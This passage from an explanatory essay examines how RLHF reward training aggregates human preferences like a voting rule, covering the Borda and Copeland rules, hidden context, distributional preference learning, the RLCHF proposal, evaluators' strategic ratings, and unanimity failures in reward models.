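Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model correctly ranks answers by their average value if hidden context only adds random noise that is independent for each answer, has the same distribution for all answers, and meets a mild technical condition. Careless mistakes might add noise of this kind, but differences in values usually don't, because they lead particular people to favor particular answers.

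Their main example concerns a company that trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college. The company asks its users which answers are more helpful. Some answers mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but most users come from richer families and would rather read about something else. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose that 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of benefit when an answer includes grant information and 20 percent gain 10. Then

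average benefit of including it = 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = +1.2

But 80 percent of the comparisons favour leaving out the grant information. With just these two answers, the reward model scores the answer without it higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the language model starts equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the fully trained model mentions the grant about once in a million replies.

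Another example in the same paper shows that reward training does not always follow the majority. It has three answers and three groups of people, who value the answers as follows.

| Share of people | Answer a | Answer b | Answer c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

A majority prefers a to b, a to c and b to c, and the averages give the same order. But the reward model ranks b first, because b's win percentages add up to more. Answer a wins 60 percent of its comparisons with b and 60 percent with c, for a total of 120. Answer b wins 40 percent with a and 90 percent with c, for a total of 130.

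Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for broad acceptability over strong support. An answer that most people find tolerable can outscore one that many people love and some dislike, which is why critics of the Borda count complain that it favours bland options. That may suit a chatbot that has to serve everyone. In the example, though, the blander answer has less than half the average value of the one it beats.

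The Borda count can also let a minority with strong views prevail, depending on which other options are available. Suppose the college chatbot chooses among 11 topics. Eighty percent of users rank essay advice one place above grant information, while the other 20 percent rank grant information first and essay advice last, ten places below. Grant information then leads essay advice by an average of 1.2 Borda points per user, so the reward model ranks it higher. If the other nine topics are removed, essay advice wins by 80 to 20. The number of topics ranked between the two serves as a proxy for how much users care, and it depends on which topics the company happened to include.

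Siththaranjan and colleagues give an identity that makes this exact. An answer's average value is the average of u(a, z) over the contexts, while its Borda count is computed by replacing each value with its percentile among all the answers in that context and then averaging the percentiles. A student who values grant information most therefore puts it near the 100th percentile, whether it is worth 10 units or 10,000.

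Limiting each person's influence in this way may not be a mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Averaging utilities gives people more weight the more strongly they feel, so a fanatic can count as much as a student in real need.

### Why comparisons cannot reveal average benefit

A developer who did want to maximise average benefit could not do so by improving the loss function. In the original college example with two answers, if the benefit to low-income students were 3 units instead of 10, the average benefit of including grant information would fall from +1.2 to −0.2, and leaving it out would be better. Everyone would still make the same choices, so the comparison data would be identical.

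Siththaranjan and colleagues use this kind of case to prove an impossibility theorem. Their proof compares two answers, one of which is worth 0 to everyone. In one world, half of the people value the other answer at 3 and half at −1, for an average of +1. In another world, the halves value it at 1 and −3, for an average of −1. In both worlds, comparisons split 50 to 50. Any deterministic method that learns from comparisons alone must therefore give the same scores in both, so it is wrong in at least one, however much data it has.

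Recording who made each comparison would not be enough. The company would learn that low-income students want grant information, but not how much they gain from it. It would have to learn that another way, for example by asking people to rate answers on a scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that if the ratings were accurate and meant the same thing for everyone, ordinary least-squares regression would recover the average. Hidden context is therefore much less of a problem for ratings than for comparisons. But accurate ratings are hard to get, as the conflicting scores in the PRISM data showed.

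Arrow's objection to adding up different people's strength of feeling also applies here. Someone who agrees with him wouldn't see the impossibility result as a loss, because there was no average to find. The college example still seems troubling on that view, since most people would think paying for college matters more than a slightly less relevant answer, even if strength of feeling has no common unit.

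### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning as a way to detect hidden context. The model gives each answer a distribution of possible values instead of one score. This distribution is meant to represent how the answer's value varies with the hidden context. One version uses a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and a categorical version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced levels.

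In the bell-curve version, the predicted chance that a beats b is

P(a over b) = Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) )

where Φ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Moral Machine model. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the chance is 92 percent. If both are 2, it falls to 64 percent. Training makes the recorded comparisons as probable as possible, as before, but the model can now account for a close split either with similar means or with wide curves. The width is not supposed to reflect a shortage of data, and it need not shrink as more comparisons arrive.

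The researchers first tried the method on invented data. Each option is a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's value is the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, its value is either twice the number or zero, with equal chances, so its average value is still the number itself. But an option at 0.9 loses nearly all of its comparisons half of the time, and by the theorem it ranks level with an option at 0.4. The scores from standard training agreed closely with the Borda count, and the new method correctly gave wide distributions to options at 0.8 and above.

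For a more realistic test, the researchers used a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of chatbot answers by which was more helpful and honest, and others by which was less harmful. A reward model trained on all the pairs isn't told which standard applied to each one. But the two parts of the dataset contained different kinds of requests, so the model could infer the standard from the question. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite standard. This made the hidden context partly artificial. The labels were also rough, since GPT-3.5 and the human annotators agreed 63 percent of the time when they used the same standard.

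To measure the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset, the researchers compute

r² = (variance of the means) / (variance of the means + average variance within each answer's distribution)

A value of 1 would mean that the text of the answers explains all the variation in value, and lower values mean there is more hidden context.

| Training data | r², bell curve | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
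| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions give the mixed data the lowest r², as they should, but the values are hard to interpret on their own. The bell-curve version gives 0.53 for the mixed data, while the categorical version gives the same value for data with a single standard. A developer could use r² to compare datasets with the same method, but no value is low enough to prove that annotators were following different standards.

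### Choosing cautiously

The distributions can also be used to rank answers more cautiously, by a low percentile of their value instead of the mean. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, because it is very helpful by one standard and very bad by the other. A safe answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer ranks higher by the mean, but at the first percentile, 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, it scores about −1.5 and the safe answer about −0.2, so the safe answer ranks higher.

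Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on 187 pairs of chatbot answers, each with one safe and one harmful answer. They also measured how often each reward model agreed with human annotators about which of two answers to a harmless request was more helpful. The cautious versions rank answers by the first percentile.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
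|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Training on harmlessness alone nearly eliminated the preference for harmful answers, but the resulting model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The cautious categorical model balanced the two goals much better. It preferred the harmful answer in 25 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model trained on the same data, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Its agreement on helpfulness was two percentage points lower than the standard model's. The cautious bell-curve model preferred the harmful answer in 38 pairs, but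 that improvement could easily be due to chance.

All of the benefit came from ranking answers cautiously. When the researchers ranked them by the mean instead, both new models preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model did. The researchers tested only the reward models' scores and did not train a chatbot with them, so the effect on a finished system could be larger or smaller.

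If developers know which standard each annotator applied, they can train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and decide openly how to combine them. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend their method for cases where nobody recorded the relevant context, such as when annotators read the same instructions differently. They also suggest that developers review the answers with the widest distributions before releasing a model. This seems the safest use of the method, because a person can then work out what the disagreement is about.

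Caution is less reliable as an automatic rule, because the new method still learns only from comparisons. In the college example, if leaving out grant information is worth 0 to everyone, then including it is worth −1 to most users and 10 to the rest. The worst case for including it is −1, so a cautious model leaves it out. If including it is worth 0 to everyone, then leaving it out is worth 1 to most users and −10 to the rest, so a cautious model includes it. The comparisons are the same in both cases, and so is the amount each user gains or loses by switching answers.

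## The 2024 position paper and its links to the earlier work

Siththaranjan and colleagues published their proof in December 2023. The same month, voting theorists and AI researchers met at the University of California, Berkeley, for a three-day workshop on social choice for AI ethics and safety. The workshop's website, SC4AI, lists the organisers as Conitzer, Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday. It also lists 27 participants, including Freedman, who had moved from Duke to Berkeley for a doctorate.

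Nine of the 27 later wrote *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* with three other researchers. It appeared at a machine learning conference in Vienna in July 2024. The twelve included philosophers and social choice theorists, as well as Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Nathan Lambert and Hailey Schoelkopf, who worked on open language models. They argue for a direction of research in this position paper, which contains no experiments.

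### The case for choosing a rule

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it. They expect this to make systems fairer, improve answers to factual questions and win wider acceptance. The expectation about factual questions relies on an argument like Condorcet's, so it depends on people not all making the same mistakes. The Pittsburgh food algorithm gives some support for the expectation of wider acceptance, since the people who helped build it trusted it, though outsiders might not.

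Conflicting feedback may make a system behave erratically. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with three evaluators who agree that a chatbot should give a reply if and only if the reply is both safe and helpful.

| | Safe? | Helpful? | Give the reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | yes | no | no |
| Evaluator 2 | no | yes | no |
| Evaluator 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

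Each evaluator is consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict the standard that everyone accepts. A common remedy is to consider only consistent sets of verdicts and pick the one closest to what the evaluators reported. In this example, the evaluators' own three sets tie. Each differs from the other two in a total of four places, while the only other consistent set, "no" to everything, differs from the three in a total of five. The remedy guarantees a consistent answer, but someone still has to break the tie.

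### Options, people and formats

It is not obvious what people would vote on in place of a list of candidates, because a chatbot can give endless replies. In principle they could choose between settings of the neural network itself, but Conitzer and colleagues dismiss that as intractable. In most reward training, the options are a few sample replies to one prompt. People could also choose a probability for each reply, so that the chatbot varies its answers. Conitzer and colleagues think this could be fairer on controversial questions, because a single fixed answer will always leave out some considerations on one side.

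Ideally, everyone the system affects would have a say. Since that is impossible, developers could draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives or delegate their vote to someone they trust. Small children and animals would need others to speak for them. Democratic elections count every vote equally, but a developer might want to give more weight to experienced evaluators, or less to people who have influenced one another.

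Conitzer and colleagues want feedback to be natural to give, informative about people's values, and usable in training. Free-form comments meet the first two conditions but were hard to train on directly. Sorting replies alphabetically would be easy and usable but would reveal nothing about values. Ranking neural networks by looking at their weights would be usable, but no human could do it sensibly. They suggest letting each person choose among comparisons, rankings, comments and rough scores such as "between 7 and 9".

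Citing the research on people who would rather flip a coin than choose a kidney patient, they also ask whether developers should correct for such behaviour. A correction assumes that the person has "true" values behind the answer. It could discard real information, and a developer could abuse it to remove inconvenient feedback. (The filter that removed the more permissive half of the harm raters, described earlier, shows how easily this could happen without any bad intent.)

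If people disagree strongly enough, it may be better to build several AI systems than to force a compromise, just as a group that can't agree on a restaurant can split up. Unlike the separate diners, though, AI systems with different goals may have to deal with one another and could come into conflict. A national government may also want one system for all its citizens.

### A jury for each prompt

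The paper's main proposal is reinforcement learning from collective human feedback (RLCHF), which adds an explicit aggregation rule to ordinary reward training. Conitzer and colleagues describe two versions that add the rule at different points.

The simpler version starts from training in which one person ranks the possible answers to each prompt. It changes the process as follows:

1. Several people, the jury, each rank the same answers.
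2. A rule that the developer has chosen combines their rankings into one.
3. The reward model trains on the combined ranking.
4. The language model trains on the reward model's scores, as before.

If the 23 voters from the first example were the jury, the reward model would learn a different winner under each of three rules, the Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs. The developer would have to pick one of these rules and could explain the choice.

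If every juror compares every answer, ordinary training on the pooled comparisons already ranks the answers by Borda count, at least under the conditions of the theorem, so choosing the Borda count would not change their order. However, a ranking does not record how close the vote was, so a jury that splits 12 to 11 can produce the same training data as a unanimous one. Ordinary training would give the split jury's answers nearly equal scores. A reward model trained only on the combined ranking might not, and the language model could then favour a narrow winner much more heavily.

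Juries also reduce the number of prompts that a given number of rankings can cover. InstructGPT's dataset has about 33,000 prompts. If one person ranks the answers to each, the same number of rankings from juries of seven would cover only about 4,700 prompts. The reward model would have to generalise from these to everything users ask, and it might do so badly even if the rule had worked perfectly on every jury.

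### Predicted ratings for a population

In the second version, the developer applies the rule later, after using two models to learn to predict what different people would think. The first model converts a person's feedback, in any format, into a numerical rating for each possible reply. Conitzer and colleagues expect this to be a language model with some extra training. The second model, ψ, learns to predict those ratings from the prompt x, the reply y and a list f of facts about the person, without using the feedback.

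The developer then draws up N such lists, f₁ to f_N, that together represent everyone the system affects. The reward for a reply is

r(x, y) = W( ψ(x, f₁, y), …, ψ(x, f_N, y) )

where W is the rule that combines the ratings, for instance their mean. If ψ ignored the facts about people, it would be an ordinary reward model.

The college chatbot shows what this could achieve. Suppose the model predicts these ratings out of 10:

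| | Richer users | Low-income users |
|---|---|---|
| Reply mentions the grant | 4 | 10 |
| Reply leaves it out | 5 | 0 |

If 95 percent of the annotators are richer users, the annotators' mean rating is 4.3 for mentioning the grant and 4.75 for leaving it out. But if richer users make up only 80 percent of the people affected, the means for the people affected are 5.2 and 4.0, and the chatbot should mention the grant. A developer can make this correction without recruiting new annotators. The result still depends on W, because the median rating is higher for leaving the grant out, at 5 compared with 4, among both the annotators and the people affected.

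The correction works only if the predictions are good. Two people with the same recorded facts get the same predicted rating, however much they disagree. *Stop "reinventing" everything to solve alignment*, an article about the paper in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, suggests that a simple sign-in form could collect these facts. A form could easily record income, but people in the kidney interviews differed over whether waiting time matters before five years, and it is hard to think of a fact about them that would predict which view they held. If W is a mean, it also needs ratings on a scale that is the same for everyone, which comparisons alone can't supply.

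### Simulated collective decisions

A developer with a model that predicts individual ratings can use those predictions directly as votes. Conitzer and colleagues call this a simulated collective decision and suggest two places to use it.

One is training, in which the simulated population votes on a set of replies to each prompt and the language model learns to imitate the winner, as it would learn from an example written by a person. This replaces reinforcement learning, so it needs no numerical reward. The vote could also elect several replies, using a rule designed to represent different groups of voters, and the developer could merge these replies into a list introduced as typical answers to the question.

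The more radical suggestion is to hold a vote each time someone uses the chatbot. The language model writes k candidate replies, the model of individual preferences predicts how N people would rate each one, and the user sees the winner. With 50 candidates and 200 simulated people, every reply would take 10,000 predictions. A chatbot has more time to make them than a car whose brakes have failed, but less than a food charity deciding where to send a donation.

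Under this proposal, the language model would only be pretrained on large amounts of text. That looks like a weakness, since such a model tends to continue a prompt rather than answer it. The voters can only choose among the model's replies, so they may have few good options.

Conitzer and colleagues also sketch a design in which the voters are principles instead of people. Annotators would rank replies and explain their rankings in terms of how well each reply satisfies principles from a fixed list. The developer would train one model to score replies on each principle and another to combine the scores. The public could choose the principles beforehand, as in Anthropic's experiment with Collective Constitutional AI.

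### Exaggerating a rating

People who know how a rule works may try to exploit it. In Conitzer and colleagues' example, three evaluators rate a reply from 0 to 10. One of them thinks it deserves a 3 and suspects that the other two will give it a 6. If everyone is honest, the mean is

(3 + 6 + 6) / 3 = 5

If the first evaluator reports 0 instead, the mean falls to 4, which is closer to the 3 they think is right. The median, the middle of the three ratings, is 6 in both cases. With the median, misreporting never helps an evaluator who only wants the final rating to be as close as possible to the one they think is right.

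But the median also ignores the first evaluator's honest opinion, and the two who agree get exactly what they want. Feffer and colleagues found the same drawback when they considered taking the median of voters' weights.

The mean may protect this evaluator less than it seems to, because the others can exaggerate too. If they each respond to the 0 by reporting 9, the mean is 6 again. The first evaluator can't go below 0 and the other two have the result they prefer, so nobody can gain by changing their rating. Three strategic evaluators using the mean can therefore reach the same result as the median, even though all three have given false ratings.

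Ratings of a single reply are a favourable case because they all lie on one line. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when people choose among three or more options, every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards a dishonest ballot. That includes the Borda count, and therefore ordinary reward training. Conitzer and colleagues note that voters have less reason to manipulate a rule if they don't know how others will vote or which rule will apply. But they don't think developers can rely on that ignorance, just as computer security can't rely on attackers not knowing how a system works.

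### How much came from the kidney study

Conitzer and Freedman are the only authors shared by the position paper and the kidney study, and their careers suggest a direct path from the study to the paper. Freedman worked under Conitzer at Duke, then researched reward modelling under Russell at CHAI, a research centre in Berkeley. In 2021, Freedman presented the kidney algorithm to a high school club in a talk about AI compatible with human values, according to CHAI's notice *Rachel Freedman Speaks at BHS STEMinist Club* (2021). Freedman's publication list also includes a 2023 paper on learning rewards from several teachers, a subject close to the position paper's.

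The designs also resemble the Duke group's ideas, though they are closer to the 2017 proposal than to the kidney study. In a 2023 lecture, Conitzer quoted the proposal's suggestion of "letting our models of multiple people's moral values vote over the relevant alternatives", which is almost a definition of a simulated collective decision. The lecture then covered the Moral Machine system, the research behind the Pittsburgh system, and the kidney study. Conitzer was quoting the old idea in the same year as the workshop, so it very likely played some part in the new paper.

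However, the slides do not mention language models or RLHF. They connect moral surveys to voting, as the Duke group had done since 2017. They also contain a version of the argument for the median, but it comes from another of Conitzer's projects, on questions such as how many gallons of gasoline are as bad as a bag of landfill trash. If three voters answer 2, 4 and 10, the median is 4, and none of them can move it closer to their own answer by lying. The position paper cites a 1980 article for the general result.

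In the position paper, Conitzer and colleagues cite the kidney study once, as an example of recruiting people through Mechanical Turk. They cite the Moral Machine voting paper in the same sentence, as an example of recruiting through a purpose-built website. They do not cite the 2017 proposal or the two papers on the Pittsburgh system. The study of coin flips is the only work on kidney allocation whose findings they use.

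For simulated decisions, the 2024 position paper instead cites two recent papers on language models. One is about writing statements that people with different views can agree on, and the other is about using language models to represent people in group decisions. Michael Henry Tessler, who co-authored both, attended the workshop.

The position paper also credits four other groups with the observation that reward training is already a form of aggregation. One of them, Siththaranjan and colleagues, cites Conitzer, but for a 2005 paper on voting rules with Tuomas Sandholm, more than a decade before the kidney study. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024), by another of the four groups, argues that learning a reward function is a problem of preference aggregation and belongs largely to social choice theory. Its co-author Ariel Procaccia had also helped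 design the Moral Machine voting system, so at least one other person moved from moral dilemmas to language models, by way of Carnegie Mellon instead of Duke.

Two talks from 2024 suggest the same conclusion. In the abstract for *Social Choice for AI Alignment* (2024), a talk given a month after the workshop, Conitzer wrote that whose feedback counts is a natural question for social choice, and he did not mention kidneys. A talk that July, *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI* (2024), introduced the paper in similar terms. Both descriptions are short, so the omission may mean little.

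Lambert's account is more informative because Lambert was on the other side of the collaboration. Lambert was already an expert on RLHF and went to the workshop mainly to talk to certain scientists. "I had no idea there were entire subfields of economics" devoted to these problems, Lambert wrote in Interconnects. For Lambert, at least, the connection began in Berkeley and did not draw on earlier surveys about patients.

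RLCHF may have come from Heitzig. In an undated slide in *Reinforcement Learning from Collective Human Feedback (RLCHF)*, Heitzig proposes that evaluators assess every possible response to a prompt using vodle, an online voting tool. The tool would turn their assessments into a probability for each response, and a collective preference model would learn from the results. Heitzig also mentioned plans for experiments on "collective RLHF" in a forum discussion about research for the coming year, 2024, titled *What new psychology research could best promote AI safety*. If the slide is from before the workshop, the paper's best-known design began as an application of a voting tool.

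Mahendra Prasad, another participant in the workshop, had connected the two fields even earlier, in a 2018 chapter called *Social Choice and the Value Alignment Problem*.

This evidence supports a modest claim of influence. The kidney study gave Conitzer and Freedman years of practice with the problem, and the 2017 proposal anticipated one of the paper's designs. But the argument about language models depends on voting theory and research into RLHF, and it would stand without the kidney study. Authors don't cite everything that shaped their thinking, so the influence could be greater than the references suggest, but showing that would take a statement from one of them.

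Later researchers treat the two lines of work as related. Halpern and colleagues cite the 2017 proposal next to the position paper in a list of works on social choice, though they leave out the kidney study. Peters, in *Proportional Representation for AI*, uses one model of repeated decisions for both RLHF and virtual democracy, the approach behind the Pittsburgh system. The shared model shows that the two problems have a similar structure, but not that work on one led to work on the other.

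### Has anyone tested RLCHF?

Apparently nobody has published a full test of RLCHF. The June 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues covers many other methods but reports no such test. The workshop met again in October 2024, May 2025 and February 2026, according to SC4AI. *Call for submissions for SC4AI'25* (Holliday, 2024) still listed learning from collective human feedback among the topics for the May 2025 meeting.

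Developers already use parts of the idea under other names. They commonly fit a reward model only to majority choices, which is the crudest form of the jury version of RLCHF, with two answers compared at a time and simple majority as the rule. But developers who do this usually treat the minority's judgments as errors to remove, whereas Conitzer and colleagues want them to consider the disagreement when choosing a rule.

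The closest experiment is in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), which compares ways of choosing pairs and combining judgments before fitting a Bradley–Terry model. With an almost unlimited annotation budget, a method based on the Borda count and the number of majority contests each option wins gave better overall rankings and more stable rewards than comparing random pairs. With a tight budget, Swiss InfoGain, another way of choosing pairs, got more information from each judgment.

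These results suggest that an explicit aggregation step can fit into ordinary reward training and may make it more efficient. They don't show whether RLCHF is fairer to people who disagree, which was the reason for proposing it. To test that, researchers could collect one set of jury rankings, use it to train a separate chatbot under each of several aggregation rules, and ask people from different groups to judge the results. The jury version would need only more annotators per prompt. The version with predicted ratings would first need a model that predicts individuals' opinions well, including those of people from groups that contributed little of the training data.

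## Where the comparison between reward training and voting holds and fails

The 2024 position paper starts from the idea that reward training already works like a vote. The Borda theorem makes this exact, but only for the idealised case where every pair of answers comes up equally often and training can set each score separately. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists what changes outside that case. An election has a fixed list of candidates, a fixed group of voters who can usually rank all of them, and one winner or a few. In reward training, the possible answers are unlimited, each annotator sees only a few of them, and the result is a function that must also score answers nobody has judged.

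### Reversing a unanimous choice

A real reward model computes all its scores from the text with the same parameters, so changing one answer's score also changes others. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest such model, which represents each answer as a list of numerical features and scores it by a weighted sum of them. Training only a last layer on top of a language model's frozen representation of the text gives a model of this kind. They proved that the best-fitting weights can rank an answer above another that every annotator prefers to it.

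Their proof uses six answers. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) need only four answers and three annotators in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. The example below follows the second construction, with two invented features scored out of 10. Two annotators care only about detail, and the third cares only about brevity.

| Answer | Detail | Brevity | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
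| A | 1.0 | 8.0 | −1.01 |
| B | 1.2 | 8.2 | −1.03 |
| C | 2.0 | 5.0 | −0.60 |
| D | 9.0 | 3.0 | −0.15 |

All three annotators prefer B to A, because B is both more detailed and briefer. On each of the other five pairs, two annotators choose the more detailed answer and the third disagrees. The Bradley–Terry fit gives detail a weight of 0.027 and brevity a weight of −0.130, so it ranks A above B.

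The disputed pairs cause this. A 2–1 split corresponds to a reward gap of log 2, or about 0.69, and the fit pulls the gaps on all five pairs toward that value. Detail alone can't bring them all close to it, because C is only one point more detailed than A while D is seven points more detailed than C. But C is also three points less brief than A, so a penalty on brevity raises C's reward relative to A's and makes the gaps more even. B is slightly briefer than A, so the same penalty lowers its relative reward by more than its tiny bonus for extra detail raises it. The mistake barely affects training, since the loss on that pair is 0.70, compared with 0.69 for a tie.

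A better reward was available. Counting detail and ignoring brevity would rank the answers D, C, B, A, which respects the unanimous choice and every majority as well. Training passes over it because the loss depends on the size of the gaps as well as the order. Ge and colleagues' theorem covers a broad family of convex losses, so swapping the Bradley–Terry loss for another common one would not remove the problem. (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out a wrong value in the published proof, which can be corrected without changing the result.)

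Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and a suitable limit on their parameters. Their counterexamples use more answers as the model becomes more flexible, from four for a weighted sum to 112 for a polynomial of degree 10. A model flexible enough to give every answer in its data a separate score would return to the idealised case, where B beats A. Hollender and Kraiczy expect the failure to extend to transformers, the networks behind language models, but have not proved it.

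None of this shows how often it happens. Nasipuri and colleagues fitted a linear reward to rankings from an experiment in which groups of five people each ranked four machine-written statements on a topic. The Bradley–Terry fit reversed 2.2 percent of the unanimous preferences and 22.7 percent of those held by a majority but not by everyone. Another method of choosing the weights reversed only 0.4 and 1.7 percent, respectively, so most of the errors came from the loss rather than the linear form. Many reward models used in practice are trained by adjusting the whole network, not just the last layer, and their error rates could be quite different.

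The mix of comparisons also affects whether a linear reward respects unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy showed that it does if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between answers evenly and all the differences have the same length. Human preference data will not meet these conditions by chance. In the example, five of the six comparisons were between a more detailed answer and a briefer one, and only one included an answer that was better on both detail and brevity.

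### From Borda to Copeland

Many developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair of answers, which changes the voting rule from Borda to Copeland. In the proof of the Borda theorem, an answer's total is the sum of its vote shares against the other answers. With majority labels, each share becomes 1 or 0, so the total is the number of other answers it beats by majority vote. The Copeland rule ranks answers by this number.

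The two rules can pick different winners. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example with three groups of people, answer a beat both of the others by 60 to 40, yet answer b came first under Borda because it beat c by 90 to 10. With majority labels, a comes first because it wins two contests, while b wins one and c wins none. Answer a also had the highest average value. The college chatbot shows the opposite effect, because 80 percent of users wanted replies without grant information and a majority label records their view as if it were everyone's.

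Majority labels would also fix the example with detail and brevity. Ge and colleagues proved that if the majority verdicts form a consistent ranking and some set of weights can reproduce it, training on majority labels will find that ranking. But they also proved that every linear rule that uses only majority verdicts sometimes reverses a unanimous preference. The features may make it impossible for the reward to match every majority verdict, so it has to reverse at least one. Since the labels record a 3–0 vote and a 2–1 vote in the same way, the data don't show which verdict to keep.

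### Comparisons that nobody made

When only one annotator judges each prompt, every pair of answers gets a single vote. The data don't show how the public splits on that pair, and the model can only estimate the split from similar prompts that other people judged. The Borda theorem then applies to an electorate that the model has inferred. The Pittsburgh food system also relied on predicted votes, but it had a separate model for each voter. Single votes may have an advantage. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, found that reward training does respect majorities under certain conditions, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes as having one evaluator label each comparison.

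The comparisons missing from a dataset can decide which option ranks first. Majorities of the 23 voters from the start prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If the data contain no comparisons of A with C, the fitted scores reproduce the other two votes exactly and rank A first, although 15 of the 23 people prefer C to A. Leaving out the comparisons of A with B puts B first, and leaving out B with C puts C first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a similar cycle to argue that the learned reward depends on which comparisons a dataset includes. Whoever assembles the data therefore has power like that of a committee chair who decides which motions to put to a vote.

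Reward training also has no official list of candidates. A language model can write the same answer in many ways, and each wording can enter the data as a separate candidate. Suppose someone adds a paraphrase of C, and the 23 voters split evenly between it and the original. C's total is now 15 + 10 + 11.5 = 36.5. B, which beats both versions by 13 to 10, has 11 + 13 + 13 = 37 and takes first place. No voter's opinion has changed, but B now has another opponent that it beats. Halpern and colleagues consider this problem especially natural for language models, which tend to produce clusters of near-identical answers.

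These effects may do less harm on average than the examples suggest. According to *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, the loss of average usefulness is small when the compared answers come from the same distribution as the model's own outputs. Some groups of users could still lose much more than the average, but the result gives developers a reason to collect new comparisons as the model changes.

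Reward training also differs from an election in how it handles unseen prompts. A reward model trained mostly on requests for recipes and emails will still score an answer about abortion, even though annotators may never have judged anything similar. The score is a guess at how a vote would have gone. To judge such guesses, Dai and Fleisig rewrite the classical conditions to cover the whole population and all possible answers, including those outside the data. Their version of unanimity requires that if everyone would prefer one answer to another by more than some margin, the rewards differ by more than that margin in the same direction.

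Dai and Fleisig's version of Condorcet's condition works less well. Under the original, an option that beats every other by majority vote should win. They replace the majority with the population's average strength of preference, which can produce a different winner. In the college example, the average preference is 1.2 units in favour of mentioning the grant, although 80 percent of users are against it. Their condition would therefore require the chatbot to overrule the majority, and developers could not tell from comparisons alone when it should do so.

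### Paid to apply a standard

Voters decide for themselves what matters and live with the result, whereas annotators do a job, often under written guidelines, and may never use the product. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, notes that about half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi, probably because labour in those countries is cheap. If annotators apply the company's standard correctly, counting their choices equally is a sensible way to reduce error, but even a fair count gives the public no say.

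The difference also changes which problems from voting theory matter. Conitzer and colleagues discuss evaluators who exaggerate. Dai and Fleisig think strategic behaviour is less pressing in reward training, because there are so many possible answers and the outcome is a scoring function instead of one winner. They cite research on simple classifiers in which about 10 percent of the people supplying data had to coordinate to change the result substantially. They suspect that poor pay incentives, incomplete instructions and ordinary cognitive biases are more common problems. Better instructions or pay would address these directly, while a different aggregation rule might not help.

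When guidelines largely determine the comparisons, it may be more accurate to treat the principles in them as the voters, as Hollender and Kraiczy do. If the guidelines ask for helpful, honest and harmless answers, each of the three principles gives a ranking of the answers, and the reward combines the rankings. This makes the failure of unanimity more important, because three principles will often agree on a comparison, whereas thousands of people seldom will. A reward model that reverses a unanimous ranking gives a higher reward to an answer that is less helpful, less honest and more harmful. The example with detail and brevity can also be read as two principles with weights of two-thirds and one-third.

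The electorate is then very small, and someone outside it has chosen its members and their weights.

### Order and size

The kidney algorithm needed little more than the order of its scores, because it used them only to break ties. Training a language model has no such safeguard. There, a gap in reward changes the relative odds of two answers exponentially:

new odds of a against b = old odds × e^((r_a − r_b)/β)

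Suppose the eight kidney patients were eight answers to a prompt, all equally likely before training, with β at 0.1. The kidney researchers tried evenly spaced scores from 1 down to 0.993. With those scores as rewards, the top answer would end up only 7 percent more likely than the bottom one. Using the logarithms of the original scores as rewards would keep the same order but produce a very different model. The 70-year-old light drinker originally scored 0.070, and the 30-year-old heavy drinker with a history of cancer scored 0.036. As answers, the first would appear several hundred times as often as the second, although a narrow majority of respondents preferred the second.

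The Borda theorem covers only the order of the scores, and two reward models with the same rankings can still produce chatbots that behave quite differently. A 55–45 split normally produces a gap of 0.20, which at the same β gives the preferred answer about 88 percent of the replies when there are two to choose from. Majority labels make the problem worse because they record only the majority's choice, so a larger gap always lowers the loss on that pair. The gap is then limited only by some other part of training, such as a penalty on large scores or the decision to stop.

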